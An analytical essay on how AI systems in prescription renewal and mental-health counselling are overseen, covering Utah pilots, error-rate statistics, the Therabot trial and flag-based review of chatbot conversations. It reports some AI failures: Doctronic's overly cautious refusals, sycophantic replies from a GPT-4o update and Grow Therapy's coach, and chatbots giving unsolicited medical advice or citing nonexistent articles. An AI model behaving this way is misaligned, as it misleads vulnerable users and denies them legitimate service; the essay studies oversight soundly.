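Another Utah pilot shows how an agreement rate depends on the way a company counts agreement. Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions that a clinician has already written. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the AI recommended. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate.

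Doctronic would fail Nolla's benchmark by the 91% figure but pass it by the 97% figure. Physicians normally disagree on some cases, so a second opinion is reasonable. But if a second physician reviews only the cases that went against the AI, the score can only go up. A fairer method would also send some approved cases to a second physician.

Both figures also rest on physicians' judgements of the information the AI had gathered, so they can't reflect objections to a side effect that nobody asked about. In April, the Utah Medical Board (2026) raised a related objection when it asked the state to suspend the whole pilot. It argued that each renewal needs a fresh clinical assessment, because patients who keep renewing without one may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. The state declined, but its rules limit how many times the AI can renew a drug before the patient must see a clinician,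 which answers part of the objection.

### Psychiatric medicines, but not counselling

Staged pilots cover some psychiatric medicines. Doctronic's list of 191 drugs includes some, and Utah has a separate agreement with Legion Health, an online psychiatric clinic, that covers only these medicines. Legion's AI may renew drugs such as common antidepressants for patients who are stable on them. It may not start a drug, change a dose, or renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires the AI to pass the patient to a clinician immediately if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

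| | Nolla | Legion | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's task | Diagnose and treat acne | Renew psychiatric drugs | Renew common drugs |
| Physician approves first | 100 patients | 250 requests | 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs |
| Agreement needed at that stage | 95% | Over 98% | Benchmarks in its agreement |
| Next stage | Review of every case, up to 500 patients | Review of the next 1,000 requests, over 99% agreement | 10% sample |
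| Later | 10% monthly sample | Random monthly sample | Random sample |

There are no results from Legion yet. It signed the agreement in mid-March 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*. Constantin (2026) reported on December 2, in *Legion Health raises $17M to let AI renew psychiatric prescriptions in Utah*, that the company still planned to launch by the end of the year.

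Doctronic's threshold of 250 used to be a total for all its drugs. Utah changed the rule so that each group of drugs has to qualify separately for the next phase. This is the main idea of entrustment, because a good record with blood pressure tablets is little evidence that the system will handle antidepressants well.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *ElizaChat* describes the pilot closest to counselling. The ElizaChat app offers young people guided conversations and coping strategies, and alerts a trusted adult when it detects high risk. Utah has authorised a phased rollout in participating school districts, with parental consent and regular reports to the state. But the state's description specifies that the AI does not provide therapy. It also sets no number of conversations that clinicians must approve before the app can run with less review. None of these Utah pilots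 lets an AI earn the right to counsel unsupervised, and some states, such as Illinois, prohibit AI therapy.

Prescription renewals were an understandable place for Utah to start, because a physician can approve or refuse each one in a few minutes. It is harder to say where a counselling task ends. If a company's chatbot were allowed to guide adults through a breathing exercise for anxiety, which sounds at least as safe as renewing a prescription for acne cream, a user could still type halfway through that she can't see the point of breathing at all. Dana's clients change the subject too, and her supervisor relies on her to notice. An AI counsellor would therefore first have to prove that it can recognise when a conversation has gone beyond its task and pass it to a person, because all the other limits on its work depend on that.

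### How many clean cases are enough?

The calculation that gave an upper limit of about 3% for the 100 AMIE conversations that Brodeur and colleagues reported works for any number of cases, and the general version is called the rule of three. It assumes that each of *n* cases has the same chance *p* of a dangerous error, and that the cases are independent. By convention, the upper limit is the error rate at which a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

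(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

If reviewers find no errors in n cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is about 3/n. After 500 clean cases, that is 0.6%. Legion's 1,250 reviewed requests, if all were clean, would lower it to 0.24%. To rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a system needs about 3,000 clean cases. If reviewers find one error along the way, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the system needs roughly 4,700 cases.

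Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm the error does. If 0.6% of Nolla's patients got an unsuitable cream, most of those patients would have irritated skin and could stop using it. If 0.6% of counselling conversations included a reply that encouraged self-harm, a service with 10,000 conversations a day would have 60 such conversations daily. The upper limit is the highest rate consistent with the evidence, so the true rate may be far lower, but a company that stops counting at 500 can't show that it is.

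#### Rare dangers need their own count

The calculation is too kind to a counselling system in another way. Most conversations never test the behaviour that matters most. Suppose one user in 100 mentions suicidal thoughts. Among 500 conversations there would be about five such users, and the other 495 conversations would tell us almost nothing about how the chatbot responds to them. If it handled all five well, the exact formula gives an upper limit of 45% for the share it would handle badly. (The 3 ÷ *n* shortcut is inaccurate for so few cases.)

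To get that limit down to 1%, reviewers would need 300 clean conversations with suicidal users, which means about 30,000 conversations altogether. Nolla's rule about hard stops has the same weakness, because "no missed hard stops" means little unless the cases include enough pregnant patients or patients with severe acne.

Tests with actors or simulated users can supply rare cases much faster. A company could run 300 conversations in which the user gradually reveals a suicide plan, each written differently. But the conversations have to resemble what real users type, and 300 rewordings of one story are much closer to one case than to 300. Similarly, 500 messages from 20 users are much closer to 20 cases than to 500.

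Reviewers also miss some dangerous replies. If they notice only half, finding none in 500 conversations puts the upper limit on the true rate at about 1.2%, twice what the simple rule gives.

By these standards nobody has ever proved that a trainee is safe. Dana's supervisor won't watch 3,000 of her sessions, and may give her more freedom after a few good recordings. The supervisor can justify this partly from long experience of other trainees, which shows that someone who responds sensibly to several different clients, and can explain why, will usually respond sensibly to the next one. We have much less experience of which mistakes go together in an AI system. A chatbot that gives a careful answer to "I want to die" may give a cheerful one to "I've finally found a way to stop being a burden."

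### What happens when the system changes

The rule of three assumes that every case has the same chance of an error. That chance may change when a company replaces the model, so the old cases can't be used to set an upper limit for the new one. AMIE's model changed after 50 of its 100 conversations, so the upper limit on the error rate for each version is about 6% rather than 3%.

Updates can make a model worse at the things a counsellor needs to do well. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, within days of releasing it. The company found that the new version was too agreeable, which included validating people's doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI had tested the update before release, and the results had looked good. A record of safe conversations with the earlier version would have been misleading about how safe the new one was.

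A new prompt can matter as much. Before withdrawing the update, OpenAI reduced the chatbot's flattery by editing the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Such edits can also make a chatbot more flattering. If a company added "be warm and never judgemental" to please its users, the chatbot might no longer question a man's decision to stop taking his lithium.

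The system may also stay the same while its users change. Suppose a chatbot mishandles 2% of conversations with suicidal users. On a general wellness app where 1% of users are suicidal, that is one dangerous conversation in 5,000. If a hospital then offers the same chatbot to patients leaving its psychiatric ward, and 10% of them are suicidal, the rate becomes one in 500. The rate may be even higher, since these patients may describe their thoughts differently.

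Doctronic's early results raise the issue in a milder form. The AI declined to renew in 28% of cases, and physicians judged 31% of those decisions overly cautious. One of its founders told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. Pilots are meant to allow such adjustments, and a supervisor would also advise a timid trainee to be less cautious. But each adjustment changes the system slightly, and a system that approves more readily has more chances to approve something it shouldn't. Cases from before the adjustment are weak evidence about the additional renewals it will now approve.

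The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), its contract with Nolla, requires written approval signed by all parties for amendments to the company's proposal, which contains the safety protocol. Whether a new model counts as an amendment depends on how precisely the proposal describes the old one. An agreement for AI counselling should name the model version and the prompt, to avoid disputes over whether changing them requires approval.

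#### Earning it back

On a strict view, a new model starts again from zero. If clinicians read 3,000 of the old version's conversations and found no problems, they have to read 3,000 of the new version's before the company can make the same claim about it. At ten minutes each, that is 500 hours, or about three months' work for one full-time clinician. A company that had one such reviewer and updated its model every month would release each new version before the reviewer had finished with the last.

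The company could save some of that work by running the old and new versions on the same set of difficult situations and having clinicians compare the replies without knowing which version wrote which. This would quickly reveal a large decline in quality. However, a saved conversation can test only the next reply, because the user's later messages responded to the old model. Longer tests need actors or simulated users. The company also has to keep replacing the situations, or the developers may train the system to pass them.

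After that, the new version should go back to closer review with real users for a while, as Utah requires after a severe adverse event. The amount of review should depend on the change. If the company corrects an out-of-date phone number in the prompt, it needs a quick check that the number works. If it changes the underlying model, it needs to review the full number of cases again before making any claim about rare errors. If only the users are new, it can keep its record for existing users and concentrate on collecting cases from the new group.

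A company would be tempted to put off fixing a dangerous reply if the fix meant three months of probation, so the rule should distinguish between changes that add caution and changes that remove it. When a company finds a problem, it should be able to make its chatbot pass more conversations to a person that same day and test the effects afterwards. But it should have to test any change that lets the chatbot handle more by itself, such as Doctronic's plan to approve more renewals, before making it.

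## What happened when clinicians read everything an AI counsellor wrote?

In the first clinical trial of Therabot, clinicians and researchers read the chatbot's replies after it had sent them. They stepped in about once for every 1,000 messages that users wrote. Users' symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list, but staff read the replies to every user, so the trial can't show how much the reading protected anyone. Few other studies have included such thorough review, and a popular app would need thousands of full-time readers to match it.

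### The trial's results

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues (2025) recruited 210 American adults through social media advertisements. The participants had major depression or generalised anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot and the other 104 to a waiting list. The app prompted its users to start a conversation every day for four weeks, and they could use it without prompts for another four. Nicholas Jacobson, the trial's senior author, explained on the podcast Depresh Mode (2025) that people on the waiting list could look for other treatment in the meantime.

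The results in the table come from the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review of the trial. Depression is in points on a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The other two rows give the difference between the groups in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
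| Fall in depression score, Therabot | 6.13 | 7.93 |
| Fall in depression score, waiting list | 2.63 | 4.22 |
| Advantage of Therabot for anxiety | 0.84 (0.38 to 1.30) | 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Advantage of Therabot for weight concerns | 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

These are large effects for any psychological treatment. Most news reports quoted a 51% average reduction in symptoms of depression, from Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*. That figure compares Therabot's users with themselves at the start of the trial. Over the same eight weeks, the waiting-list group's scores also fell, by more than half as much as those of Therabot's users, so a good part of the 51% would probably have happened anyway. Participants also knew which group they were in, which can affect how people fill in a questionnaire about their mood. Heinz and colleagues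 call for a trial that compares Therabot with an active treatment.

### How staff read the conversations

Participants had agreed that staff would read their conversations. In *Can a Chatbot Treat Depression?* (2025), an episode of the podcast What's Your Problem?, Jacobson recalled monitoring every message to and from the chatbot during the first half of the trial, usually within about an hour, and not sleeping much. Other team members were reading too. The trial began on 11 March 2024 and the researchers had their main results by 18 May, according to its registry entry, *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety, and Eating Disorders*. If most of the conversations took place in those ten weeks, the team had almost 400 user messages a day to read, plus the chatbot's replies. People often wrote in the middle of the night.

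Staff contacted users for two reasons. The first was danger to the user. According to Hepburn's *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now*, a separate model checked for signs of a crisis. When it found them, a button that could connect the user to emergency services or a crisis line flashed on the screen, and a staff member called or texted the user. Therabot kept talking even if the user ignored the button and refused the call, because Jacobson thought that cutting people off from something they were willing to use could do serious harm. Grow Therapy's tool instead pauses the conversation. Neither study compared the two policies.

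Staff also contacted users to correct bad replies, and most of the problems they found surprised them. Before the trial, the team had spent about two years trying to provoke dangerous replies, for instance by asking for help with losing weight or arguing that suicide was justified. During the trial, several users described symptoms of a sexually transmitted disease in detail and asked how to treat them. Therabot answered as if it were a doctor. Jacobson considered the advice fairly reasonable, but Therabot should have told the users to see a doctor, so staff contacted them all to recommend it.

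This is the best argument in the trial for reading everything. A filter for suicidal language would not have been designed to flag a conversation about a rash, and nobody had built a filter for medical questions because nobody had expected them. Once the team knew about the problem, they could use software to look for it. Full reading is therefore likely to be most useful early on, when the developers don't yet know what will go wrong.

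### One contact per thousand messages

Users sent an average of 260 messages each, though the number ranged from one to 1,557. Staff had to step in 15 times over safety concerns and correct 13 inappropriate replies. Multiplying the average by the size of the group gives

106 × 260 ≈ 27,600 user messages

27,600 ÷ (15 + 13) ≈ 985 messages per intervention

The average seems to cover only the 95% of the group who used Therabot, since the lowest message count it includes is one. If so, there were about 26,000 messages, or one intervention for every 940. Either way, the rate is about one intervention per 1,000 messages.

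That figure makes interventions sound rarer than they were for the people involved. There were 28 interventions among about 101 users, or more than one for every four people. Some users may have had several, so the share of people whom staff contacted was probably lower. The rate per person is more useful to a company deciding how many staff to hire.

Only the 13 corrections count as errors by the chatbot, or about one for every 2,000 replies if Therabot replied once to each message. In the crises, according to Jacobson, Therabot responded appropriately and staff contacted the user to make sure they had more support. Both counts include only what staff noticed. The trial also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, severe depression, mania or psychosis, according to *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026).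 Staff still had 15 safety concerns to deal with, so a service open to anyone should expect more.

### What did the reading contribute?

The trial compared a waiting list with Therabot plus staff who read its messages. Measuring what the staff added would have required a third group that used Therabot without anyone reading the messages. That would have been reckless in a first trial with depressed people, so it is understandable that the researchers left it out.

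We can still make a rough guess about symptoms. Because staff read each reply after the user had seen it, their reading did not improve the reply itself. It could help mainly through the 28 interventions. Suppose each involved a different person and lowered that person's depression score by five points, a change that clinicians regard as meaningful. The average for the whole group would fall by

28 × 5 ÷ 106 ≈ 1.3 points

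After four weeks, the groups differed by 3.5 points, so even on generous assumptions the interventions explain well under half of the difference. Knowing that clinicians were reading may also have reassured users or made them take the exercises more seriously, but it could equally have made them hold something back.

Safety is harder to judge. If a correction sent someone with an infection to a clinic, the depression questionnaire would not show it. The number of interventions also does not show how many made a difference, because some users may already have called a crisis line or booked a doctor's appointment before anyone reached them. A future trial could record, for each contact, whether the user had already sought help and whether they answered. The 13 corrections give some support to Heinz and Jacobson's view that no generative AI is ready to treat people alone, but that remains a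 clinical judgement, because the trial did not test the AI without oversight.

A trial of another chatbot, Woebot, suggests how to test the effect of having staff read conversations. *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* compared 81 people who used a version with generative AI with 79 who used a rule-based version. The versions were otherwise the same, so the design isolated the effect of the generative AI. Researchers could isolate the effect of staff reading in the same way, by choosing at random whose conversations staff read. After the trial, clinicians could review both groups' transcripts and count the dangerous replies that nobody had followed up.

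The newer Therabot trials may not settle the question. One tests a version for people with cannabis use disorder who also have anxiety and depression. It has a planned enrolment of 15 people and no comparison group, according to FindATrial's *Using a chatbot to help with anxiety and depression*. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) mentions several more trials in clinical settings that were finishing or about to start in July. Jacobson and Heinz have founded a company to bring Therabot to the public, but Valley News (2026) reported in August that Therabot was still available only in approved studies.

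### Two pilots in which clinicians read less

Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, tested a chatbot made by their employer, the American mental health company Spring Health. The company paid 125 adults with at least mild anxiety or depression to use it for an hour a week for two weeks. Software checked every conversation for signs of harm, and a clinician read each flagged transcript within two hours.

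Ten of the 125 users (8%) triggered an alert, and none of them needed a phone call. Five of the alerts concerned possible self-harm. In those conversations, users mentioned death in connection with panic attacks or loved ones, or described risk factors such as feeling like a burden, but none expressed suicidal thoughts. The researchers had set the software to be over-cautious, and ten false alarms is an acceptable result of that choice.

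But the pilot was unlikely to contain many emergencies, because the researchers had excluded anyone who reported thoughts of suicide or self-harm in the previous two weeks, anyone with a serious mental illness and anyone already in therapy. Only 184 of the 3,406 people they screened were eligible. If clinicians read only the flagged transcripts, they can't learn what the software missed. Even if it missed nothing, zero calls among 125 users is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2.4%, by the rule of three.

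Therapists in a Romanian pilot saw even less. *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care* (Tulbure, Spătaru and colleagues, 2026) describes the pilot, which gave university students with mild to moderate symptoms four weekly group sessions and a chatbot to use between them. Seventeen students completed the programme. Their therapists could read a conversation only if the student shared it or flagged it as inappropriate. No student flagged anything, and Tulbure and colleagues conclude that no inappropriate interactions occurred.

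That conclusion relies on students recognising bad advice. Sharing was also very uneven. Going by the averages, the 17 students had about 74 conversations and shared about 31. One student shared 26 of those, so the other 16 shared about five between them. Some students said it was easier to open up to the chatbot than to the group, and one had used it during something like a panic attack. A therapist would want to know about both, but human supervisees also tend to leave out what is hardest to say.

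### How often does anyone read at all?

Olisaeloka and colleagues reviewed 21 generative AI chatbots built for mental health, in studies from 11 countries. On a generous count, seven had some kind of continuing human oversight. For one, the researchers only stayed in touch with participants, and for two others, moderators monitored conversations and reviewed content that software had flagged. Therabot and three others had close supervision. Trained counsellors supervised VCounselor's replies in real time, and clinicians monitored Limbic Care's conversations as part of group therapy in Britain's National Health Service. ExpandXR uses AI characters in augmented reality to help people practise facing their fears, and therapists watched throughout and could end the exercise. Most of the remaining studies reported no human monitoring. A few may have had some without mentioning it, though that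 would be an odd omission in a paper about a therapy chatbot.

The review also lists the failures that these studies recorded:

- HopeBot, which screens people for depression, answered simulated suicidal messages with general reassurance instead of directing the user to emergency care.
- Another chatbot cited articles that did not exist.
- Woebot's generative version produced four undesirable replies, including one that endorsed being hungover.
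- Therabot gave the inappropriate replies, such as medical advice, that staff corrected 13 times.

The chatbots can't be ranked fairly by the number of errors recorded for each. Therabot has the most, at least partly because people were reading its replies. Only the Woebot and Therabot studies reported a formal process for recording adverse events, and none of the 21 studies defined what an adverse event was. A developer's report of no problems is therefore hard to interpret unless we know who checked for them.

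### How many readers would a large service need?

Reading time depends on message length. If a user's message and the chatbot's reply total 80 words, they take about 20 seconds to read, plus another ten to decide whether anything is wrong. At that rate, one person would need about 220 hours to review Therabot's 26,000 exchanges, or nearly eight hours for each intervention. By comparison, the team spent over 100,000 hours building Therabot, much of it writing and checking example dialogues to train it on.

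Users spent an average of 6.18 hours with Therabot, and reading one user's conversations would take a little over two hours. So a clinician could read about three hours of AI counselling in an hour. Reading everything might suit a clinic with a few hundred patients, but it is much more supervision than trainees get. Dana has about one hour of supervision for every eight hours with clients.

For a million users, the total depends mostly on how much people use the chatbot. The table uses the same 30 seconds per exchange for all three studies and assumes that a full-time reader can read for 30 hours a week.

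| | Exchanges per user | Period | Reading time per user | Readers for a million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 260 (average) | 8 weeks | 130 minutes | 9,000 |
| Spring Health | 157 (median) | 16 days | 79 minutes | 19,000 |
| Romanian students | 40 (average) | 34 days | 20 minutes | 2,300 |

Spring Health's users were paid for their time, so its figure is probably too high for an ordinary app. Therabot's figure could be too low, because Heinz and colleagues say the usage took place over four weeks, which would double the number of readers. But at least one person used Therabot on 60 days, so eight weeks seems more likely. None of the figures allows for a second reader to check the first, or for attention fading when little goes wrong.

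Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that reading every interaction is unlikely to work at scale, and staffing figures support this. According to Dartmouth, the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. At Therabot's rate, one full-time reader covers about 110 users, so if every provider gave up therapy to read chatbot conversations, they would cover about 7% of those patients. Other trained staff could do some of the reading, as they did in the trial, but the law may limit this. Valley News reports that a Vermont law signed in June 2026 requires a licensed professional to check any mental health advice written by AI before the patient sees it, whereas Therabot's readers were usually up to an hour behind.

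Software could do most of the reading, but staff would still be needed. If a million people used Therabot as the trial's participants did, and had safety concerns at the same rate, staff would have to call or text about 2,700 of them a day.

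## When nobody can read everything, how should conversations be chosen for review?

A service with more conversations than its clinicians can read should use several methods to choose which ones they review. Users' questionnaire scores can show who is getting worse over several weeks, and software can flag a dangerous exchange within seconds. Clinicians also have to read a random sample of the conversations that neither method flagged, because otherwise the service can't estimate how many serious problems it has missed.

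Supervisors of trainees face the same problem on a smaller scale. Dana chooses the ten minutes of recording that her supervisor sees each week. If the supervisor sometimes picked a recording at random, she would sit through more uneventful sessions, but she might also see mistakes that Dana missed.

### Scores that show who is getting worse

One of the best-known systems for routine outcome monitoring began with a company that wanted to review fewer cases. In *Progress Feedback and the OQ-System*, Lambert (2015) recalls advising the company, a large business that managed mental health care. It could save money if its case managers stopped checking every therapist's work and concentrated on clients who were not responding to treatment. To identify them, it needed a quick measure of how each client was doing.

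Lambert's questionnaire, the OQ-45, has 45 questions about the past week, and clients complete it in about five minutes before each session. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, so the total runs from 0 to 180, and higher totals mean more distress. People in outpatient treatment average about 81, and people outside treatment about 45. A change of 14 points or more is too big to dismiss as measurement error.

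*Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas et al., 2024) explains that the alarm rule compares each client with earlier clients. Researchers use earlier clients' records to work out the usual range of scores as therapy goes on. When a client's score is much worse than that range, the software marks the client as "not on track" and alerts the therapist. Suppose people who start at 80 usually fall to about 70 by the fifth session. A client who starts at 80 and scores 90 at that point might trigger the alarm, even though a ten-point rise is too small to count as deterioration by itself.

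Without the scores, therapists are bad at spotting these clients. Hannan, Lambert and colleagues (2005), in *A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk*, compared therapists' predictions with those of a rule of this kind. According to Lambert, 20 trainees and 20 experienced therapists said after each session whether they expected the client to finish therapy worse off than at the start. They knew that they were competing with a statistical method and that about 8% of clients usually deteriorate. Over three weeks they made predictions about 550 clients, 40 of whom got worse. They predicted deterioration only three times, and only one of those predictions, made by a trainee, was correct.

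Lambert says the rule identified 36 of the 40. The abstract of the original article gives 100%, with 85% identified by the third session. Either figure is far better than the therapists' one in 40, but the comparison somewhat favoured the rule. When only 7% of clients get worse, a therapist who wants to be right as often as possible should answer "no" unless she thinks deterioration more likely than not. The rule can flag clients much more freely. Lambert says 20–40% of clients go off track, several times the share who end up worse. Still, caution alone hardly explains why therapists named only three such clients after being told to expect about 44.

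A supervisor who relied on the therapists' notes would have missed most of these clients too. In *Do we Know When our Clients Get Worse?*, Hatfield, McCullough and colleagues (2010) studied 70 sessions at a university counselling centre in which the client's score was at least 14 points worse than at the start. Therapists noted that the client had got worse in 15 cases (21%), wrote nothing about progress in 41, and recorded an improvement in two. Even when the score had worsened by 30 points or more since the previous session, therapists mentioned it in only 13 of 41 notes. Some may have noticed the change without writing it down, but a supervisor reading the notes would still have missed it.

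#### What the alarm achieves

Finding clients who are getting worse is only useful if somebody can then help them. De Jong, Conijn and colleagues (2021), in *Using progress feedback to improve outcomes and reduce drop-out*, combined 58 studies with 21,699 patients in which some therapists received progress scores and others did not. The feedback improved symptoms by 0.15 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.20). On the OQ-45, that is less than four points. The effect was hardly larger for clients who were not on track, at 0.17. (The abstract gives an interval of 0.11 to 0.22 for this group and the results section gives 0.09 to 0.25, but both exclude zero.)

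Fewer clients dropped out when therapists had feedback, 20.9% compared with 24.5%. The share who deteriorated was 4.6% with feedback and 5.4% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Part of the benefit for symptoms may come from clients giving more cheerful answers as the weeks go by because they know their therapist will look at the questionnaire. The effect was 0.19 in studies that measured the outcome with the same questionnaire the therapist saw, but 0.08 in studies that added an independent measure.

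Off-track clients gained most when the alarm came with help for the therapist. The effect was 0.04 when therapists saw only raw scores, 0.12 when they also saw how the client compared with expected progress, and 0.36 when the system added support tools. In Lambert's system, the main tool is a second questionnaire about the client's motivation, social support, recent life events and relationship with the therapist. Lambert describes a therapist whose client, a student about to marry, kept asking his opinion of wedding dresses. He thought she was avoiding her fears about marriage. After an alarm, the second questionnaire showed problems with social support, and he realised that her parents disapproved of her fiancé. He suggested inviting them to a session.

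Lambert's group reports much larger benefits. In its six studies, feedback with support tools cut deterioration among off-track clients from 20.1% to 5.5%. Five of the studies were done at one university counselling centre, and Lambert is a partner in the company that sells the system, so the broader meta-analysis is a safer guide to what another clinic should expect.

Later work has not changed this picture much. In a 2024 review, de Jong and colleagues list eleven meta-analyses, whose overall effects range from negligible to medium, and say that many of the trials were weak. They add that some studies of people with very severe problems found no benefit and possibly some harm, and that an alarm without guidance can demoralise therapists. *Improving Outpatient Psychotherapy for Adults With Major Depressive and Anxiety Disorders*, a trial protocol from January 2026, summarises the evidence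 similarly. *How measuring progress during therapy changes the work of therapists* (Center for Psychotherapy Research, 2025) describes an analysis of 47 qualitative studies, which concluded that the benefits depend on how carefully therapists bring the scores into their sessions.

These trials mostly tested whether alarms help clients, which is a harder test than whether they help a supervisor decide which cases to discuss. Lambert recommends that trainees take off-track clients to supervision first. Outcomes for off-track clients whose therapists had no feedback support this, since one in five got worse and fewer than one in four had a good outcome. The supervisor would spend time on some clients who were going to recover anyway, but most of the clients discussed would have needed something to change.

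### Harms that build up over weeks

Repeated scores would be especially useful with chatbots, because a conversation can be harmless on its own and still belong to a harmful pattern. For example, a woman might tell a chatbot about her day every night at one in the morning and get kind, sensible replies. After two months, the conversations last three hours instead of half an hour, she is exhausted at work, and she no longer phones her sister. A clinician who read any one of those conversations would probably mark it as fine.

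*It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes this sort of harm as compulsive use, lost sleep, withdrawal from other people and attention that narrows around the chatbot. It argues that most safety tests miss this harm because they judge a single reply or the end of a short scripted exchange. In the worst cases it discusses, the danger also grew over a long period. A 16-year-old in California sent ChatGPT more than 3,000 messages about his mental health and suicidal thoughts over several months before he killed himself in April 2025.

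Long conversations can also make the system less reliable. Morrin and colleagues cite an OpenAI test in which the August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable replies about suicide and self-harm as the conversation grew longer. The October version was steadier. Both models are now old, but the result is a good reason to review long conversations more often than short ones, whichever model a service uses.

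A weekly questionnaire could reveal a slow decline if it included the right questions. A depression score might miss the woman in the example, who may feel better for the company while she loses touch with everyone else. Questions about sleep, time with other people and the urge to keep chatting would be more likely to catch the problem. Morrin and colleagues propose several measures of this kind. They also suggest asking people how certain they feel of their beliefs after a conversation, which could help detect delusions as they develop. They warn that two people can write much the same words in very different states of mind, and that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say least.

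A company could check usage records, without asking users anything, for people whose time with the chatbot keeps rising or who have started writing in the middle of the night. But somebody who writes at three in the morning may be a nurse on a night shift, so these records are better for deciding whose conversations to review than for deciding who is unwell.

The alarm rule would need rebuilding because it compares each person with similar people from the past, and clients in weekly therapy are a poor comparison for someone who opens an app twice a day. A company would have to use its own earlier users. If the chatbot had made many of those users dependent on it, the rule would treat growing dependence as normal progress. The company could avoid this by basing the expected scores on people who improved and stayed well, which requires contacting them after they stop using the app.

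#### People who are hard to follow

Even a clinic struggles to collect repeated scores. At the counselling centre that Hatfield and colleagues studied, a receptionist handed clients the questionnaire before every session. More than 7,000 clients came over five years, but only 4,253 had two scores. No rule based on changes in scores could have flagged the other 40% or so.

Tracking progress is even harder with a chatbot that people can use without an account. If somebody writes from a phone on Monday and a borrowed laptop on Friday, the company may count two users with one conversation each. Others return after a month, when their last score is a poor guide to how they are now. Even in the Therabot trial, where staff knew who everyone was, at least one person sent only one message, which is too little to plot progress from.

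A user who stops filling in the questionnaire may have recovered, lost interest or gone into hospital. If users who are getting worse are more likely to stop, the service will look safer than it is. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 users are getting worse, and that only 40% of them complete a second questionnaire, compared with 80% of the rest. The company will have second scores from 760 people, of whom 40 are worse, so it will estimate the rate of deterioration at about 5% when the true rate is 10%. Reviewers should therefore read some of the conversations that end abruptly, and some from users who disappear after a bad score.

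### Software that flags conversations

An automated detector can flag an exchange without knowing who the user is or whether she will come back. The fullest account of how a company uses such flags concerns Grow Therapy's coaching tool. Scult and colleagues call its oversight human-on-the-loop, meaning that people oversee the system and selected cases without approving every reply. It has three layers, which the company used across 352,649 conversations in about ten months:

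1. **Before release**, psychologists write the tool's instructions, which forbid it to diagnose, recommend medicines or handle a crisis. The company then tests it on simulated clients. One of them starts by asking for help with anxiety and gradually reveals that he is taking more than his prescribed dose.
2. **During each conversation**, a safety model pauses the chat and alerts the therapist if it detects a serious concern. If the concern is mild, the tool asks the client about safety and suggests sources of help.
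3. **After the conversation**, another model scores it for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Licensed psychologists and social workers then read a selection.

In the third layer, reviewers prioritise conversations in which the safety system intervened. They also review a larger share of conversations that scored badly or were unusually long, and a random sample of unflagged conversations.

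Their reading led to at least two corrections. Reviewers noticed that the tool was sending people with symptoms of panic to crisis services, so the company changed the thresholds. Scult and colleagues say that later checks found fewer unnecessary alerts and no loss in detecting real danger. Reviewers also found that the coach was sycophantic when clients described quarrels. It agreed with their descriptions of other people when it should have helped clients consider their own part. The model adopted the client's view more when it could see more of the earlier conversation. The company gave the coach less of that history, and the coach's scores for avoiding sycophancy improved.

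In both cases, people found a pattern by comparing conversations. If the tool sent a single panicky client to a crisis line, that would look like reasonable caution, and one reply that sided with a client against her mother might even be right.

#### What "four times" leaves out

Human reviewers were about four times as likely to judge a conversation poor if the scoring model had flagged it as lower quality, so the flags do contain real information. But Scult and colleagues do not report the rate for either flagged or unflagged conversations. Reviewers might have found problems in 20% of flagged conversations and 5% of the others, or in 0.4% and 0.1%, so we can't tell from the ratio how common poor conversations were.

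The ratio also can't tell us what share of the poor conversations the flags caught, because that depends on how many conversations the model flagged. If it flagged a fraction *f* of them all, then

share of poor conversations flagged = 4*f* ÷ (1 + 3*f*)

If the model flagged 5% of conversations, it caught only 17% of the poor ones. If it flagged 10%, it caught 31%, and to catch half it would have had to flag 20%. Scult and colleagues write that flagging captured a substantial proportion of the quality concerns, which may be true, but a fourfold difference is compatible with most of the poor conversations being among those that nobody flagged. (This concerns general quality. The safety model in the second layer may do better or worse at finding emergencies.)

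The company must already have most of the missing figures, since its reviewers read a random sample of unflagged conversations. Three of the paper's five writers are Grow Therapy employees, and the other two have ties to the company, one as an adviser and one as a research collaborator. These ties are no reason to disbelieve the fourfold difference, but they make the absolute rates more important, because readers need those rates to judge the system for themselves.

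### How much can a detector find?

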